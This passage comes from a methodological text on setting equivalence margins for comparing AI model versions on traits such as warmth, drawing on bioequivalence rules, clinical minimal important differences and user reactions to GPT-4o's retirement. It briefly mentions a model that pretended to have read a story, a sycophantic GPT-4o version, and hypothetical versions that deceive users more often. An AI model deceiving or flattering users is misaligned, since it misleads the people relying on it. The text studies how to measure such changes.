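The rule was still in use in 2026. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, compared two language models that adjust a loudspeaker's sound on request. Eleven listeners rated both models' responses to 30 requests on a five-point scale. Stylianou and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.88 for the ratings, so the rule would set the margin at 0.44. They chose a stricter margin of 0.25, and the 90% interval for the difference, from 0.002 to 0.229, lies within that margin.

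The figure of 0.88 matches the variation left after the statistical model removes differences between listeners and between requests. With those differences included, the standard deviation is about 1.15 and the rule gives a margin of 0.57. The standard deviation between requests alone is 0.50, which gives a margin of 0.25. The same 660 ratings can produce margins that differ by a factor of more than two. The result passes at all of these margins, though only narrowly at the smallest.

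Other researchers judge a margin against the spread between different models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* defends its five-point margin by comparing it with the gap of 30 to 48 points between the eight models it tests for equivalence and a separate, high-fidelity group. Five points is small by comparison, but the size of the gap depends on which other models the study includes, and it has no bearing on how much five points matters to someone choosing among the eight.

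### Comparing the old version with itself

Variation within a version looks like a better source for a margin. If two measurements of the old version differ by three points, a three-point difference between the old and new versions seems unremarkable.

A margin taken from statistical spread cannot work if the only variation is sampling error. Suppose the developer sets the margin at 1.96 standard errors, the largest difference that two samples from one version would usually show. The margin is 5.7 points with 500 responses per version and 0.4 points with 100,000. The two invented versions, warm in 30.0% and 30.5% of their replies, would pass the equivalence test with 500 responses, because the 90% interval of −4.3 to +5.3 fits inside the margin. They would fail with 100,000, because the interval of 0.16 to 0.84 does not fit. The developer would again have a better chance of passing with less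 data, which is the problem equivalence testing was meant to solve. Even truly identical versions would pass only about 25% of the time, whatever the sample size.

Something similar happens when analysts report the smallest margin their data would satisfy. Zhang and Yang do this for several comparisons, but instead of claiming equivalence they call the results "exclusion bounds", meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large. One comparison had only 33 observations, with an estimated difference of 0.08 standard deviations and a bound of 0.43, and they treat it as inconclusive.

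Variation from wording, settings and serving does not shrink in this way. Let $\omega$ be the standard deviation of the old version's true average score across conditions that the developer regards as equally acceptable, such as different phrasings of the same standing instructions. If the developer picks two such conditions at random and collects $n$ independent replies in each, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

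$$2\omega^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single replies. More replies reduce the second term to zero and leave the first unchanged. A margin based on the first term is

$$\Delta = 1.96\sqrt{2}\,\omega \approx 2.8\,\omega.$$

If the true averages are roughly normally distributed, two randomly chosen conditions differ by more than the margin only one time in 20. When $\omega$ is 1.5 points, the margin is 4.2 points.

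To estimate $\omega$, the developer has to vary the conditions deliberately and then subtract the sampling noise. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, does this for one setting by comparing each of five models with random sampling switched off and at its provider's default, on 100 items per task in each of six languages. Many studies have no such comparison. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which tests how well models turn written rules into workflows, generated each answer only once, with random sampling switched off. The paper says its intervals therefore leave out the effects of random generation, paraphrased prompts and example order, and names this as the main remaining threat to its estimates.

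A single repetition is not enough either, because one pair of runs gives very little information about how far apart such runs usually end. The two pairs of training runs in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* that differed only in random seed ended 0.013 and 0.003 apart in loss. The paper's main margin of 0.03 is larger than both differences. All ten pairs of models passed at that margin, but only five passed at 0.02. If the differences between seeds follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a difference of 0.013 is compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from 0.006 to 0.4. Ten repetitions would narrow this range to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

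Wang and colleagues provide the measurements most relevant to character. They had eight models fill in the questionnaire twice for each invented person, in separate conversations with no life event in between. The models answered with random sampling off, so differences between the two sets of answers presumably came from noise in how the providers ran the models. The table compares these differences with the changes after a model read about a life event and wrote a reflection on it.

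| Model | Average change in a trait, no event | Average change in a trait, after an event |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.025 | 0.228 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.028 | 0.237 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.051 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.064 | 0.100 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.080 | 0.144 |

These are average sizes of change, regardless of direction. On the retest, Grok-4.3 varied about three times as much as Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B and InternLM3-8B were among the three steadiest of the eight models on the retest, but they changed the most after a life event. For Qwen2.5-14B, a margin taken from the retest is a ninth the size of one that counts responses to life events as ordinary variation. Richter and colleagues' tolerance ε similarly depended on the choice of yardstick.

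### Reliable change

Psychotherapists have long used a self-comparison to judge single patients. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, defined the *reliable change index* as the difference between a patient's scores before and after treatment, divided by the typical size of a difference due to measurement error alone:

$$RC = \frac{x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}}}{s\sqrt{2(1-r)}}.$$

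Here $s$ is the standard deviation of scores between patients, and $r$ is the reliability of the questionnaire, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. If the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the therapist concludes that the patient has probably changed. Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* builds on this clinical method. Wang and colleagues use a more direct version and count a change as real if it exceeds 95% of the changes on the retest.

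This threshold has the same defect as sampling error when used as a margin for the average of a trait, because a shorter test gives a wider margin. For a single prompt that gets warm replies 30% of the time, the smallest reliable change is 40 percentage points with ten replies from each version and 4 points with 1,000.

Jacobson and Truax required more than reliable change before they called a change meaningful. They also asked whether the patient had moved out of the range typical of people with the disorder and into the range typical of people without it. Answering that required scores from healthy people, which cannot be derived from measurement error. If a developer shows only that a change between model versions is smaller than the threshold for reliable change, the test might have missed a meaningful change.

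### Disagreement between people

Human graders disagree with one another, and some researchers use this disagreement to set a margin. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, asked whether a language model could replace one member of a group of people who label texts or rate films. They measured the group's agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Their margin is

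$$\Delta = \text{fraction} \times (\alpha_a - \alpha_b),$$

where $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are the agreement within two separate groups of people labelling the same items. They suggest a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. The table gives their results for film ratings and for judgements of whether political statements were true, with the variation of the margin over ten repetitions.

| Task | Margin | All human | One person replaced by GPT-4o mini | One person replaced by random labels |
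|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 |
| Political statements | 0.034 ± 0.030 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 |

The model passed the equivalence test on films (p = 0.004) but not on political statements (p = 0.155), even though replacing a person changed the agreement on the statements by only 0.002. The margin for the statements varied by almost as much as its average size. If two groups of people happened to agree equally well, the margin would be zero and no model could pass the test.

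The last column shows a more serious problem. On political statements, random labels reduced agreement by only 0.008, well inside the average margin of 0.034. The random labels failed the test, but they would have passed with enough data and the margin fixed at 0.034. Each group had 43 people and, as He and colleagues calculate, the effect of replacing one member is inversely proportional to the size of the group. Their margin, however, comes from the difference between two whole groups. A developer can make the same mistake by using the spread of single replies as the margin for an average over thousands of replies.

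The multiplier also needs a justification. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of probe (small models trained to read information from a larger model's internal activity). It sets its margin at 0.03, twice a tolerance of 0.015 based on how much results vary among the top three layers. Using He and colleagues' multiplier of 0.5 instead would make the margin a quarter as wide.

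### The 80 to 125% rule

The best-known margin is the one drug regulators use to approve generic drugs. They normally require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average exposure to the original's to lie between 80% and 125%. Exposure means both the total amount of drug that reaches the blood and its peak concentration there. The limits reflect a medical judgement that a difference of about 20% in exposure is unimportant for most drugs, and were not derived from statistical spread.

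The limits look lopsided but are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, where ratios become differences:

$$\ln 0.80 = -0.223, \qquad \ln 1.25 = +0.223.$$

If the generic delivers 80% as much as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the generic, so the verdict is the same whichever product is the numerator. Statisticians take natural logarithms of the measurements and run an ordinary TOST with a margin of 0.223.

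Spread enters the rule with *highly variable* drugs, where one person's exposure varies by more than about 30% from one dose to the next. Showing equivalence within the usual limits would take very large trials, even for two identical products. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Investigation of Bioequivalence* (2010) therefore allows wider limits for the peak concentration of such drugs:

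$$e^{\pm 0.76\,s_w},$$

where $s_w$ is the standard deviation, on the log scale, of one person's repeated responses to the original drug. The company has to give the original to the same people at least twice to measure it, which is a self-comparison of the reference product. With 40% variation the limits are about 75% and 134%. They stop widening at 50% variation, where they reach 69.84% and 143.19%, and the estimated ratio itself must still lie between 80% and 125%.

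A developer can't just copy the percentage limits that drug regulators use. For a version that is warm in 30% of replies, those limits allow anything from 24% to 37.5%. For one that is warm in 90%, they allow a fall to 72%, which nearly triples the share of replies that are not warm, from 10% to 28%. If the developer had scored the replies that are not warm instead, the same change would have fallen far outside the limits. Regulators never have to choose between scoring a trait and scoring its opposite, because drug exposure has no such opposite.

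### Does tolerated variation make a change harmless?

Margins from self-comparison and from human disagreement rest on the same reasoning, which He and colleagues express by saying that their margin reflects "what is already tolerated" between people. *NOLLI* uses it too, matching its ten-point margin to the tolerance it already allows when sorting puzzles into levels of difficulty. For model versions, the argument runs as follows:

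1. The old version's score varies by some amount $V$ when only the sampling, wording or settings change.
2. Users have experienced this variation.
3. It has done them no harm.
4. The harm from a difference depends only on its size.
5. Therefore a difference of $V$ or less between the old version and the new one does no harm.

Measurement can settle the first premise, provided that the score captures what matters. In the translation study, the scores missed a difference that readers noticed. The study's three-point margin was smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators, and the annotators' scores for coherent documents were equivalent to their scores for documents stitched together from several translators' work. When readers were asked to pick the passage by a single translator, they chose the coherent one 87.3% of the time. Even the strictest margin on those scores would not have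 revealed the incoherence.

The second premise is often false for individual users. If a company writes its standing instructions once and never changes them, its customers don't experience the effect of rewording. The third premise is hard to establish. Doctors have prescribed many highly variable drugs for years and have records of how patients fared, but a model version may have been in use for only a few months, and users who were badly served may have left.

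The fourth premise is the weakest, because random variation averages out and a shift between versions does not. In a service with ten million conversations a day, where 30% of replies are warm, single replies vary widely, but the daily total of warm conversations varies by only about 1,450 through chance. A fall of two percentage points in warmth would remove 200,000 of them every day. In the retest of invented people, Grok-4.3's trait scores changed by 0.080 on average for a single person. If those changes were independent and equally likely in either direction, the average over 100 people would typically move by only 0.008. A new version that moved everyone by 0.08 in the same direction would affect every user and change the average by ten times as much.

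Defenders can reply that some within-version variation also persists. Suppose a company happens to word its assistant's instructions in a way that makes the assistant three points cooler than an equally good wording would. Customers get the cooler assistant for as long as those instructions stay in place, yet hardly anyone thinks the company owes them a justification for the difference. On this view, the developer should base the margin on $\omega$, which describes lasting differences between conditions, and leave out the noise between replies.

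This answers the objection about averaging well and rules out the very wide margins that come from single replies, but it does not fully restore the fourth premise. Companies' different wording choices raise warmth in some products and lower it in others, so the overall level stays about the same. A new version can lower warmth in all of them at once, including products whose users depend on a warm reply.

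Another objection is that a more erratic model gets a wider margin. Based on the retest, Grok-4.3 would get more than three times the margin of Qwen2.5-14B, so its next version could drift more than three times as far and still count as the same. Developers would also have less reason to make a model steadier, since doing so would narrow the margin for its next version. Defenders answer that people who use an erratic model have learned not to rely on its exact tone, so a given shift harms them less. They can also point to the European equivalence limits for highly variable drugs, which widen only up to a fixed point and come with a separate limit on the estimated difference.

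A developer could adopt both safeguards, but would have to base the numbers on something other than the model's own variation. The European guideline, for example, allows the wider limits only if the company gives a sound clinical reason why a larger difference in peak concentration does not matter. For drugs where a slightly wrong dose can be dangerous, it narrows the limits to between 90% and 111%.

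## Margins taken from what people notice and what a change causes

Regulators can tighten the limits for certain drugs because doctors have seen what a slightly wrong dose does to patients. A developer can't tell from trait scores alone which differences in warmth or candour matter, so they need to compare the scores with an *external anchor*, an independent judgement or outcome. The anchor might be people's reports that a new version seems different, or harm they suffer because it deceives them more often.

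### The minimal important difference

Medical researchers met this problem when clinical trials began to rely on questionnaires about quality of life. Few doctors could say what a 0.3-point improvement in a breathlessness score meant for a patient, though they knew roughly what a given fall in blood pressure meant. Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989), in *Measurement of health status*, compared changes in such scores with *global ratings of change*, in which patients say how much better or worse they feel than before. Among patients with chronic heart or lung disease who reported a small change, scores had changed by an average of about 0.5 per question on a seven-point scale. Researchers call this kind of threshold the *minimal important difference*.

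Anvari and Lakens (2021), in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, applied the method to a mood questionnaire. They looked for the smallest change in score at which people say they feel different. Jaeschke and colleagues instead wanted a difference that patients would see as a benefit and that could justify a change of treatment. People can notice a shift in mood without caring about it, so a margin based on noticing will often be smaller, and so stricter, than one based on importance.

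Global ratings also depend on memory, and patients may not accurately remember how they felt three months ago. *Assessing the minimal important difference in symptoms* tested an alternative in which patients compare themselves with other patients who have the same condition. A developer can avoid this problem more easily, because a rater can read replies from both versions side by side.

Setting a margin from an anchor takes more work than setting it from the spread of the scores, but the two methods are not interchangeable. Turner, Schünemann and colleagues compared them on four medical scales and concluded, in the words of their title, that *The minimal detectable change cannot reliably replace the minimal important difference*. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (2025), a review of psychology studies that test against a smallest effect of interest,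 found that many did not justify the value properly and some gave no justification.

### An anchor study for model versions

For a trait such as warmth, a study could proceed as follows:

1. Collect replies to realistic prompts and score each one for the trait.
2. Assemble pairs of response sets whose scores differ by known amounts, including some pairs with no difference.
3. Show the pairs to people who resemble the model's users, without saying where the replies came from, and ask them to rate each pair "same", "slightly different" or "clearly different".
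4. Work out how the share of people who notice a difference rises with the difference in scores.
5. Decide how large a share is acceptable, find the corresponding difference in scores, and calculate its uncertainty.

The replies in the first step should resemble what users actually receive. Giving each version a personality questionnaire would take less effort, but the answers may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ranked personality traits in eight open models, first from questionnaires and then from the probabilities that each model assigned to replies to real queries. Two questionnaires for the same traits gave rankings with an average correlation of 0.77, but their correlations with the rankings from reply probabilities were only 0.26 and 0.11.

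The second step is hard because warm replies also tend to be longer, and raters may react to the length. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, avoided this problem in a test of software for finding differences between texts. They generated stories about male doctors from a single prompt, then changed the pronouns in some of them so that the share of male doctors was the only systematic difference between two groups. Warmth is harder to edit than a pronoun, but an analyst can at least match the sets for length and accuracy.

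The following numbers are invented. Each set contains 20 replies to the same 20 prompts. Six replies (30%) in the first set are warm, and the second set has zero to six more warm replies than the first. For each difference, 400 people rate one pair each.

| Difference in warm replies | Same | Slightly different | Clearly different | Noticed, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
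| 5 points | 76% | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 points | 66% | 27% | 7% | 18% |
| 15 points | 52% | 36% | 12% | 35% |
| 20 points | 38% | 42% | 20% | 53% |
| 30 points | 17% | 41% | 42% | 79% |

In the first row, 20% of people report a difference in warmth that isn't there. The last column removes these false alarms. If $d$ is the share who report any difference and $f$ is the share who do so when there is none, the share who really notice is

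$$q = \frac{d - f}{1 - f}.$$

Suppose the developer will accept a change that 10% of people notice. A straight line between the second and third rows puts that threshold at 7 points, with a 90% interval from about 5 to 9. A cautious margin is 5 points, because the true threshold may well be lower than 7. With only 100 people per row, the interval would run from about 3 to 11, and the cautious margin would be 3 points. So a developer who uses the lower end of the interval gets a wider margin by collecting more ratings, whereas a margin set as a multiple of the standard error gets narrower.

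The 10% is the developer's decision about how many disappointed users to accept, and it can't be derived from statistics. If the developer chose 50%, the estimate would be 19 points.

The original medical calculation would work badly here because the analyst could move the margin by adding or dropping rows. Averaging the score differences of all the pairs that people rated "slightly different" gives 16 points, but leaving out the last row reduces this to 12.5. The analyst chooses the mix of large and small changes in this design, whereas in a clinical trial it comes from the patients.

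The margin also depends on how many replies each person reads. Suppose two versions are warm in 30% and 50% of their replies, and a reader sees ten random replies from each and counts the warm ones perfectly. In 24% of cases, the warmer version's sample will contain no more warm replies than the other's, and the reader will miss the 20-point difference. Someone who had a thousand conversations with each version could in principle detect a difference of about 4 points. Ratings of short samples therefore give a margin that is too wide for people who use a model every day. To set a margin for daily users, the developer could ask volunteers to accept an unannounced switch at some point over several weeks and then report whether the assistant had changed.

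The volunteers might be able to give their verdict soon after the switch. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users reacted to new models, found that for GPT-5, reactions in roughly the first nine days correlated at 0.78 with the study's main results, which cover a longer period.

### How well do people notice differences?

Hedderich and colleagues also asked 50 people to describe any differences between two groups of ten short texts. In one task, the texts described a doctor, whose gender differed between the groups. In the other, they described a harvest, with corn in one group and beans and maize in the other. Fewer than 60% of participants found the difference in gender, and only 25% found the difference in crops. In the harvest task, 54% reported other differences, although the crops were the only systematic one.

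The texts had at most 30 words, because a pilot study suggested that longer ones would overwhelm people. The differences came from changes to the prompt, not from a new model version, and participants had no attachment to either group of texts. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many regular users would notice a change in warmth. They do show why an anchor study needs pairs with no difference. The same problem appeared in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026), where ten people judged the tone of recorded speech. They labelled 56% of the frustrated recordings as frustrated, but also 25% of the neutral ones.

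When Hedderich and colleagues showed people the words that distinguished the groups, more participants found the difference, especially in the harvest task. So whether people notice a difference depends partly on whether they know where to look. Once a few users post that a new version has become colder, others will check, and a difference that went unnoticed in a blind test may become obvious to thousands of people.

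A larger body of evidence shows how much models' traits differ, but not whether people would notice. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) present a tool that compares replies in pairs. For the revised paper, which covers models released in 2026, they sent 500 prompts to models from three families and compared each reply with one from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Another language model judged which reply in each pair showed more of each of 40 traits. A trait's *strength* is the share of pairs in which the tested model showed more of the trait, minus the share in which it showed less, so it ranges from −1 to +1.

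The table gives the largest gap in strength between any two models of the same family.

| Trait | ChatGPT (3 models) | Claude (4 models) | Gemini (3 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and italic text | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Longer replies | 1.08 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Compliments on the user's question | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Empathy | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Admitting limits or uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
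| **Average of all 40 traits** | **0.26** | **0.13** | **0.13** |

Findeis and colleagues conclude from the averages that ChatGPT's personality has been the least stable, but the gap between the families comes largely from changes in formatting and length. Gemini's friendliness and its habit of complimenting users changed more than ChatGPT's, so someone who cares about warmth would rank the families differently from someone who cares about layout.

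None of these figures is a margin, because strength measures how consistently one model shows more of a trait, not how much more. If a new version made every reply one sentence longer, and the judge detected this each time, the strength for length would be its maximum of 1, even if no user noticed. The judge also had to choose one reply whenever a trait applied to the pair, whereas an anchor study would have to let people answer "same".

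### The replacement of GPT-4o

Users noticed at least one model replacement without prompting. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. It brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after protests, then planned to withdraw it again on 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

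Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 X posts from the first protest, written by 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described work that depended on it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar comments in Japanese and English. One Japanese user had found the old model warmer, "like a friend of my heart". Other complaints were about competence. One Reddit user in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* had valued GPT-4o's critiques of fiction and said GPT-5 pretended to have read a story when it hadn't.

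These posts show that some people noticed a change and cared about it, but a developer can't use them to set a margin. People who saw no difference had little reason to post. The protesters also knew that OpenAI had replaced the model, and many objected to losing the choice. Lai argues that this loss of choice turned individual complaints into a collective protest, so some of the anger might have followed any forced replacement, even by a very similar model.

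Usage figures are no easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* says only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But if only paying subscribers could choose it, the figure understates how many people preferred it. In a service with 100 million daily users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people. OpenAI also says feedback about GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so it treated the complaints as informative.

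Measurements of the models don't match what users reported. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 on empathy and five other qualities.

| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
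| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

Keeman and Keeman conclude that empathy did not change, because the differences between the three models were not significant (p = 0.115). That inference is invalid, but their figures can be used to test equivalence. If the 70 conversations per model are independent, the 90% interval for the difference in empathy between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini is about −0.1 to +0.3 points. The two models are therefore equivalent in empathy on these scenarios under any margin above 0.3 points. Nobody knows whether users would notice a difference of 0.3 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

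Findeis and colleagues even found a change opposite to the complaints. Their judge rated GPT-5-Chat friendlier (strength 0.26) and more empathetic (strength 0.15) than GPT-4o.

There are several possible explanations. Keeman and Keeman think users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. Their test used the smallest GPT-5 model, which may behave differently from the one the protesters were using. They also gave every model standing instructions to be warm, which could have hidden a difference in default warmth. Findeis and colleagues used general prompts and single replies, so they would have missed anything that emerges over a long emotional conversation. Users may also have wanted GPT-4o's flattery back. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that critics had called one version of GPT-4o sycophantic.

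When many users report a change but a score stays the same, the developer should first suspect that the score doesn't measure what they noticed. If it doesn't, no margin on that score can protect users from the change. The users could still be wrong about what changed, and a blind comparison of replies from the two versions would help to check.

Outsiders may no longer be able to run such a study on GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated the model in March 2025 but never released a fixed, dated copy of the updated version. Findeis and colleagues used the latest dated copy, from November 2024, so their comparison may not involve the GPT-4o that people missed. A developer has to collect ratings, or at least a large number of replies, before withdrawing the old version.

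### Changes that nobody notices

An anchor based on what people notice fails for some of the changes that matter most. The clearest example is a version that deceives users slightly more often, because people don't notice successful deception. They would rate its replies "same", and the study would produce a wide margin.

Other changes go unnoticed because each user sees only a small part of the output. When Hedderich and colleagues asked for stories about a doctor named Li, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 raised the share of female doctors from 56% to 79%. In stories about a Kenyan farmer, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the main character many different names, while its successor GPT-4o-mini used "Juma" in most of them. A person who asks for one story can't detect either change, but a publisher of thousands of stories would spread it widely. Users can also miss an improvement if they never have the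 kind of conversation it affects. In a scenario about a child who self-harms, Keeman and Keeman found that GPT-4o scored 3.6 for detecting the crisis in the early messages, whereas GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

For changes like these, the developer can base the margin on consequences instead. If the rate of deceptive replies rises by $\delta$ over $N$ conversations, the expected number of additional cases is $N\delta$. A rise of 0.1 percentage points over 100 million conversations adds

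$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 100{,}000$$

cases. To turn this into a margin, the developer has to estimate the probability $h$ that one such case leads to a serious harm, and decide on the largest number $T$ of additional harms that would be acceptable:

$$\Delta = \frac{T}{N h}.$$

Suppose one deceptive reply in 100 causes a serious financial loss, and the developer would accept no more than 1,000 additional losses. The margin is then 0.1 points, which the developer can use in a non-inferiority test.

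Multiplying by 100 million makes almost anything look important, though. A 0.1-point rise in the use of emojis would also affect 100,000 conversations. *Not all effects are indispensable* (2022) warns psychologists against this habit and criticises how researchers use an influential article by Götz and colleagues (2021) to defend small effects. Of the 48 works that had cited the article, 31 did so to argue that some effect was important, and none considered arguments that the effect might not matter. The paper calls for reasoning that others can check. For deception, this would mean evidence that users believe the false statements, that they act on them, and that what they lose outweighs whatever the new version does better. The estimate of $h$ is usually the least reliable part of the calculation, and a tenfold error in it makes the margin wrong by a factor of ten too.

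Whether $N$ belongs in the formula is open to dispute. For a single user, a 0.1-point rise adds one deceptive reply per 1,000 conversations, however many other people use the service. If each user finds that risk acceptable, it seems odd for it to become unacceptable when more people sign up. Drug regulators do not normally narrow the limits for a generic drug because it sells well. However, the developer makes one decision that affects everyone, and 100,000 deceptions are worse than ten. A large developer can also spread the cost of a stricter test over more users. That cost is a reason to give $N$ some weight, because it makes sense to spend more on testing when more people would be harmed.

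Margins based on consequences can be too narrow to test. If 1% of the old version's replies are deceptive, ruling out a rise of 0.1 percentage points takes about 122,000 independent trials per version. If the developer would accept only 50 additional losses, the margin falls to 0.005 points and the number of trials rises to about 49 million. A developer who can't run that many can still publish the upper limit that the data support and the number of additional cases it allows, for example that the evaluation could not exclude 100,000 more deceptive replies.

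### Should moral traits have narrower margins?

Research on personal identity offers another reason to treat traits unequally. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine someone whose mind had changed, for instance after a brain transplant or a drug, and to judge how far they were still the same person. People judged that changes in moral traits affected identity more than changes in memory, perception and other aspects of personality.

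Strohminger and Nichols then looked for the same pattern in real cases. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), they surveyed 248 relatives of patients with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia (which often alters social and moral behaviour) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (which mainly affects movement). The relatives were most likely to feel that a patient had become a different person when the patient's moral character had changed, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

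If people judge language models in the same way, a developer who claims that a new version has the same character should set a narrower margin for honesty than for formality, even where the harm would be equal. The anchor study can test this if the analyst asks whether two sets of responses seem to come from the same assistant, instead of whether they differ. The more quickly the answer turns to "no" as a trait changes, the narrower the margin for that trait should be.

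Until someone does this, the argument rests on a finding about humans. Relatives of a patient have known one person, in one body, for decades. Most users have no such history with a language model, and may think of it as a product and infer little from its name about what is behind it. The protests over GPT-4o also fit the finding poorly. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", which sounds a lot like a judgement of identity, but the posts that Lai describes as attachment are about companionship, not honesty. A defender could answer that warmth towards a friend is partly a moral quality, but then the finding would favour a narrow margin for warmth as well and would no longer distinguish the two traits.

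People's judgments can also differ from what is true. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a threshold for how much of a person's psychology must carry over, and surveys can't show whether he put it in the right place. For deception, the argument from harm already supports a narrow margin without relying on any view about identity.

### A user, an auditor and a claim about identity

A single margin for every purpose will be too loose for some behaviors or too strict for others. If the developer applies the 5-point margin from the invented rating study to deception, a new version could pass the test even if its deception rate rose from 1% to almost 6%, which would add nearly five million deceptive replies in 100 million conversations. If the developer instead applies a margin of 0.1 points to everything, showing that two versions are equally warm would take about 3.6 million responses from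 each, compared with 1,440 at a margin of 5 points. Almost no upgrade could pass, and the extra strictness would protect users from differences they can't perceive.

Even when each trait has its own margin, people can disagree about how large the margin for a trait should be. Suppose a new version is 4 points warmer than the old one. Most users in the invented study would not notice, but a safety auditor may allow a rise of no more than 2 points if warmer versions also tend to agree with users' mistakes. Someone who wants to say that the model has kept its character needs a third margin, based on ratings of whether it still seems to be the same assistant.

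Users also differ in how readily they notice a change. A margin set so that 10% of people notice a change gives all raters equal weight, but that 10% may include most of the people who talk to the model every evening. If such users make up one in a thousand, a random sample of 400 raters will include none of them about two thirds of the time. A developer who sells the model as a companion should recruit these people deliberately and calculate a separate margin for them.

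The developer can run one evaluation for all these purposes and publish the interval for each trait, along with each margin and the reason for it. An interval from −1 to +3 points for warmth would support the claim that most users will notice no difference, because it lies inside a margin of 5 points. It would not satisfy the auditor, because it includes rises of more than 2 points.

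## Fixing the margin before seeing the data

A developer who already has the interval, such as −1 to +3 points for warmth, can always find a margin that contains it. A developer who originally had two points in mind can decide that four is closer to what users notice. *Prespecification* prevents this by having the developer write down the margin and the rest of the analysis before looking at the data. *Preregistration* also puts the dated plan where outsiders can check it.

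The 5% error rate depends on this, because TOST limits the chance of a false claim only at a margin that the results did not influence. Suppose a developer believes that a change of two points matters, and the new version really is two points warmer. With 9,000 responses per version, the risk of calling the two equivalent depends on how far the developer will stretch the margin after seeing the interval:

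| Widest margin the developer will accept | Chance of a claim of equivalence |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 5% |
| 2.5 points | 18% |
| 3 points | 42% |
| 4 points | 90% |

Nothing in the published result would look wrong. It would give a margin, an interval inside it and a p-value below 0.05.

A margin fixed early can still be a poor one. A developer who chooses a 20-point margin a year before seeing the data keeps the 5% error rate but learns almost nothing about whether users will notice a change.

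### What the plan has to fix

A developer can also leave the margin alone and change something else until the interval fits. A plan for the warmth example therefore has to cover more than the number two. It might specify:

- the claim, that the average warmth of two named versions, each with its standing instructions and settings, differs by less than two points either way
- the prompts, 9,200 drawn at random from last month's traffic, with one response from each version
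- the scorer, a fixed version of the grading model with fixed instructions
- the exclusions, so that a prompt drops out only if a version returns a technical error, and a refusal counts as not warm
- the analysis, a single paired TOST at the 5% level once all the responses are in.

The last item matters because an analyst who checks the results five times along the way, and stops at the first pass, raises the risk of a false claim from 5% to about 13%. (The sequential tests described earlier avoid this, but the analyst has to choose one of them in advance.)

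Excluding even a few responses can change a score by a large part of the margin. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, 47 people rated how closely each model's answers matched an expert's, and the score is the average shortfall from a perfect rating. A refusal counted as the worst possible rating. Only 82 of the 29,140 ratings were refusals, but two thirds of those came from Claude and Gemini, mostly on questions about safety. According to the paper, leaving out the refusals would lower Claude's shortfall on those questions from 46.1% to 43.8%, a change of nearly half the study's five-point margin.

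Even a written plan can leave a choice open, as Singh found in his audit of claims about compressed models. His registered plan set a margin of two points for every claim and said he would also use a claim's own margin if it stated one, but none did. He first applied two points throughout and found that 1 of 12 evaluations was too small to support its claim. He then read the provision about a claim's own margin to mean that he could use each source's largest reported loss. Smaller margins need larger samples, so the count rose to five. It fell to four when he removed a claim about image captions, which his method could not score. He published that figure but withdrew it ten days later, because a reported loss is a result, not a standard anyone had set. The final count was 1 of 11. Readers can trace these changes because he logged each one with its date and noted whether he had already seen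 results when he made it.

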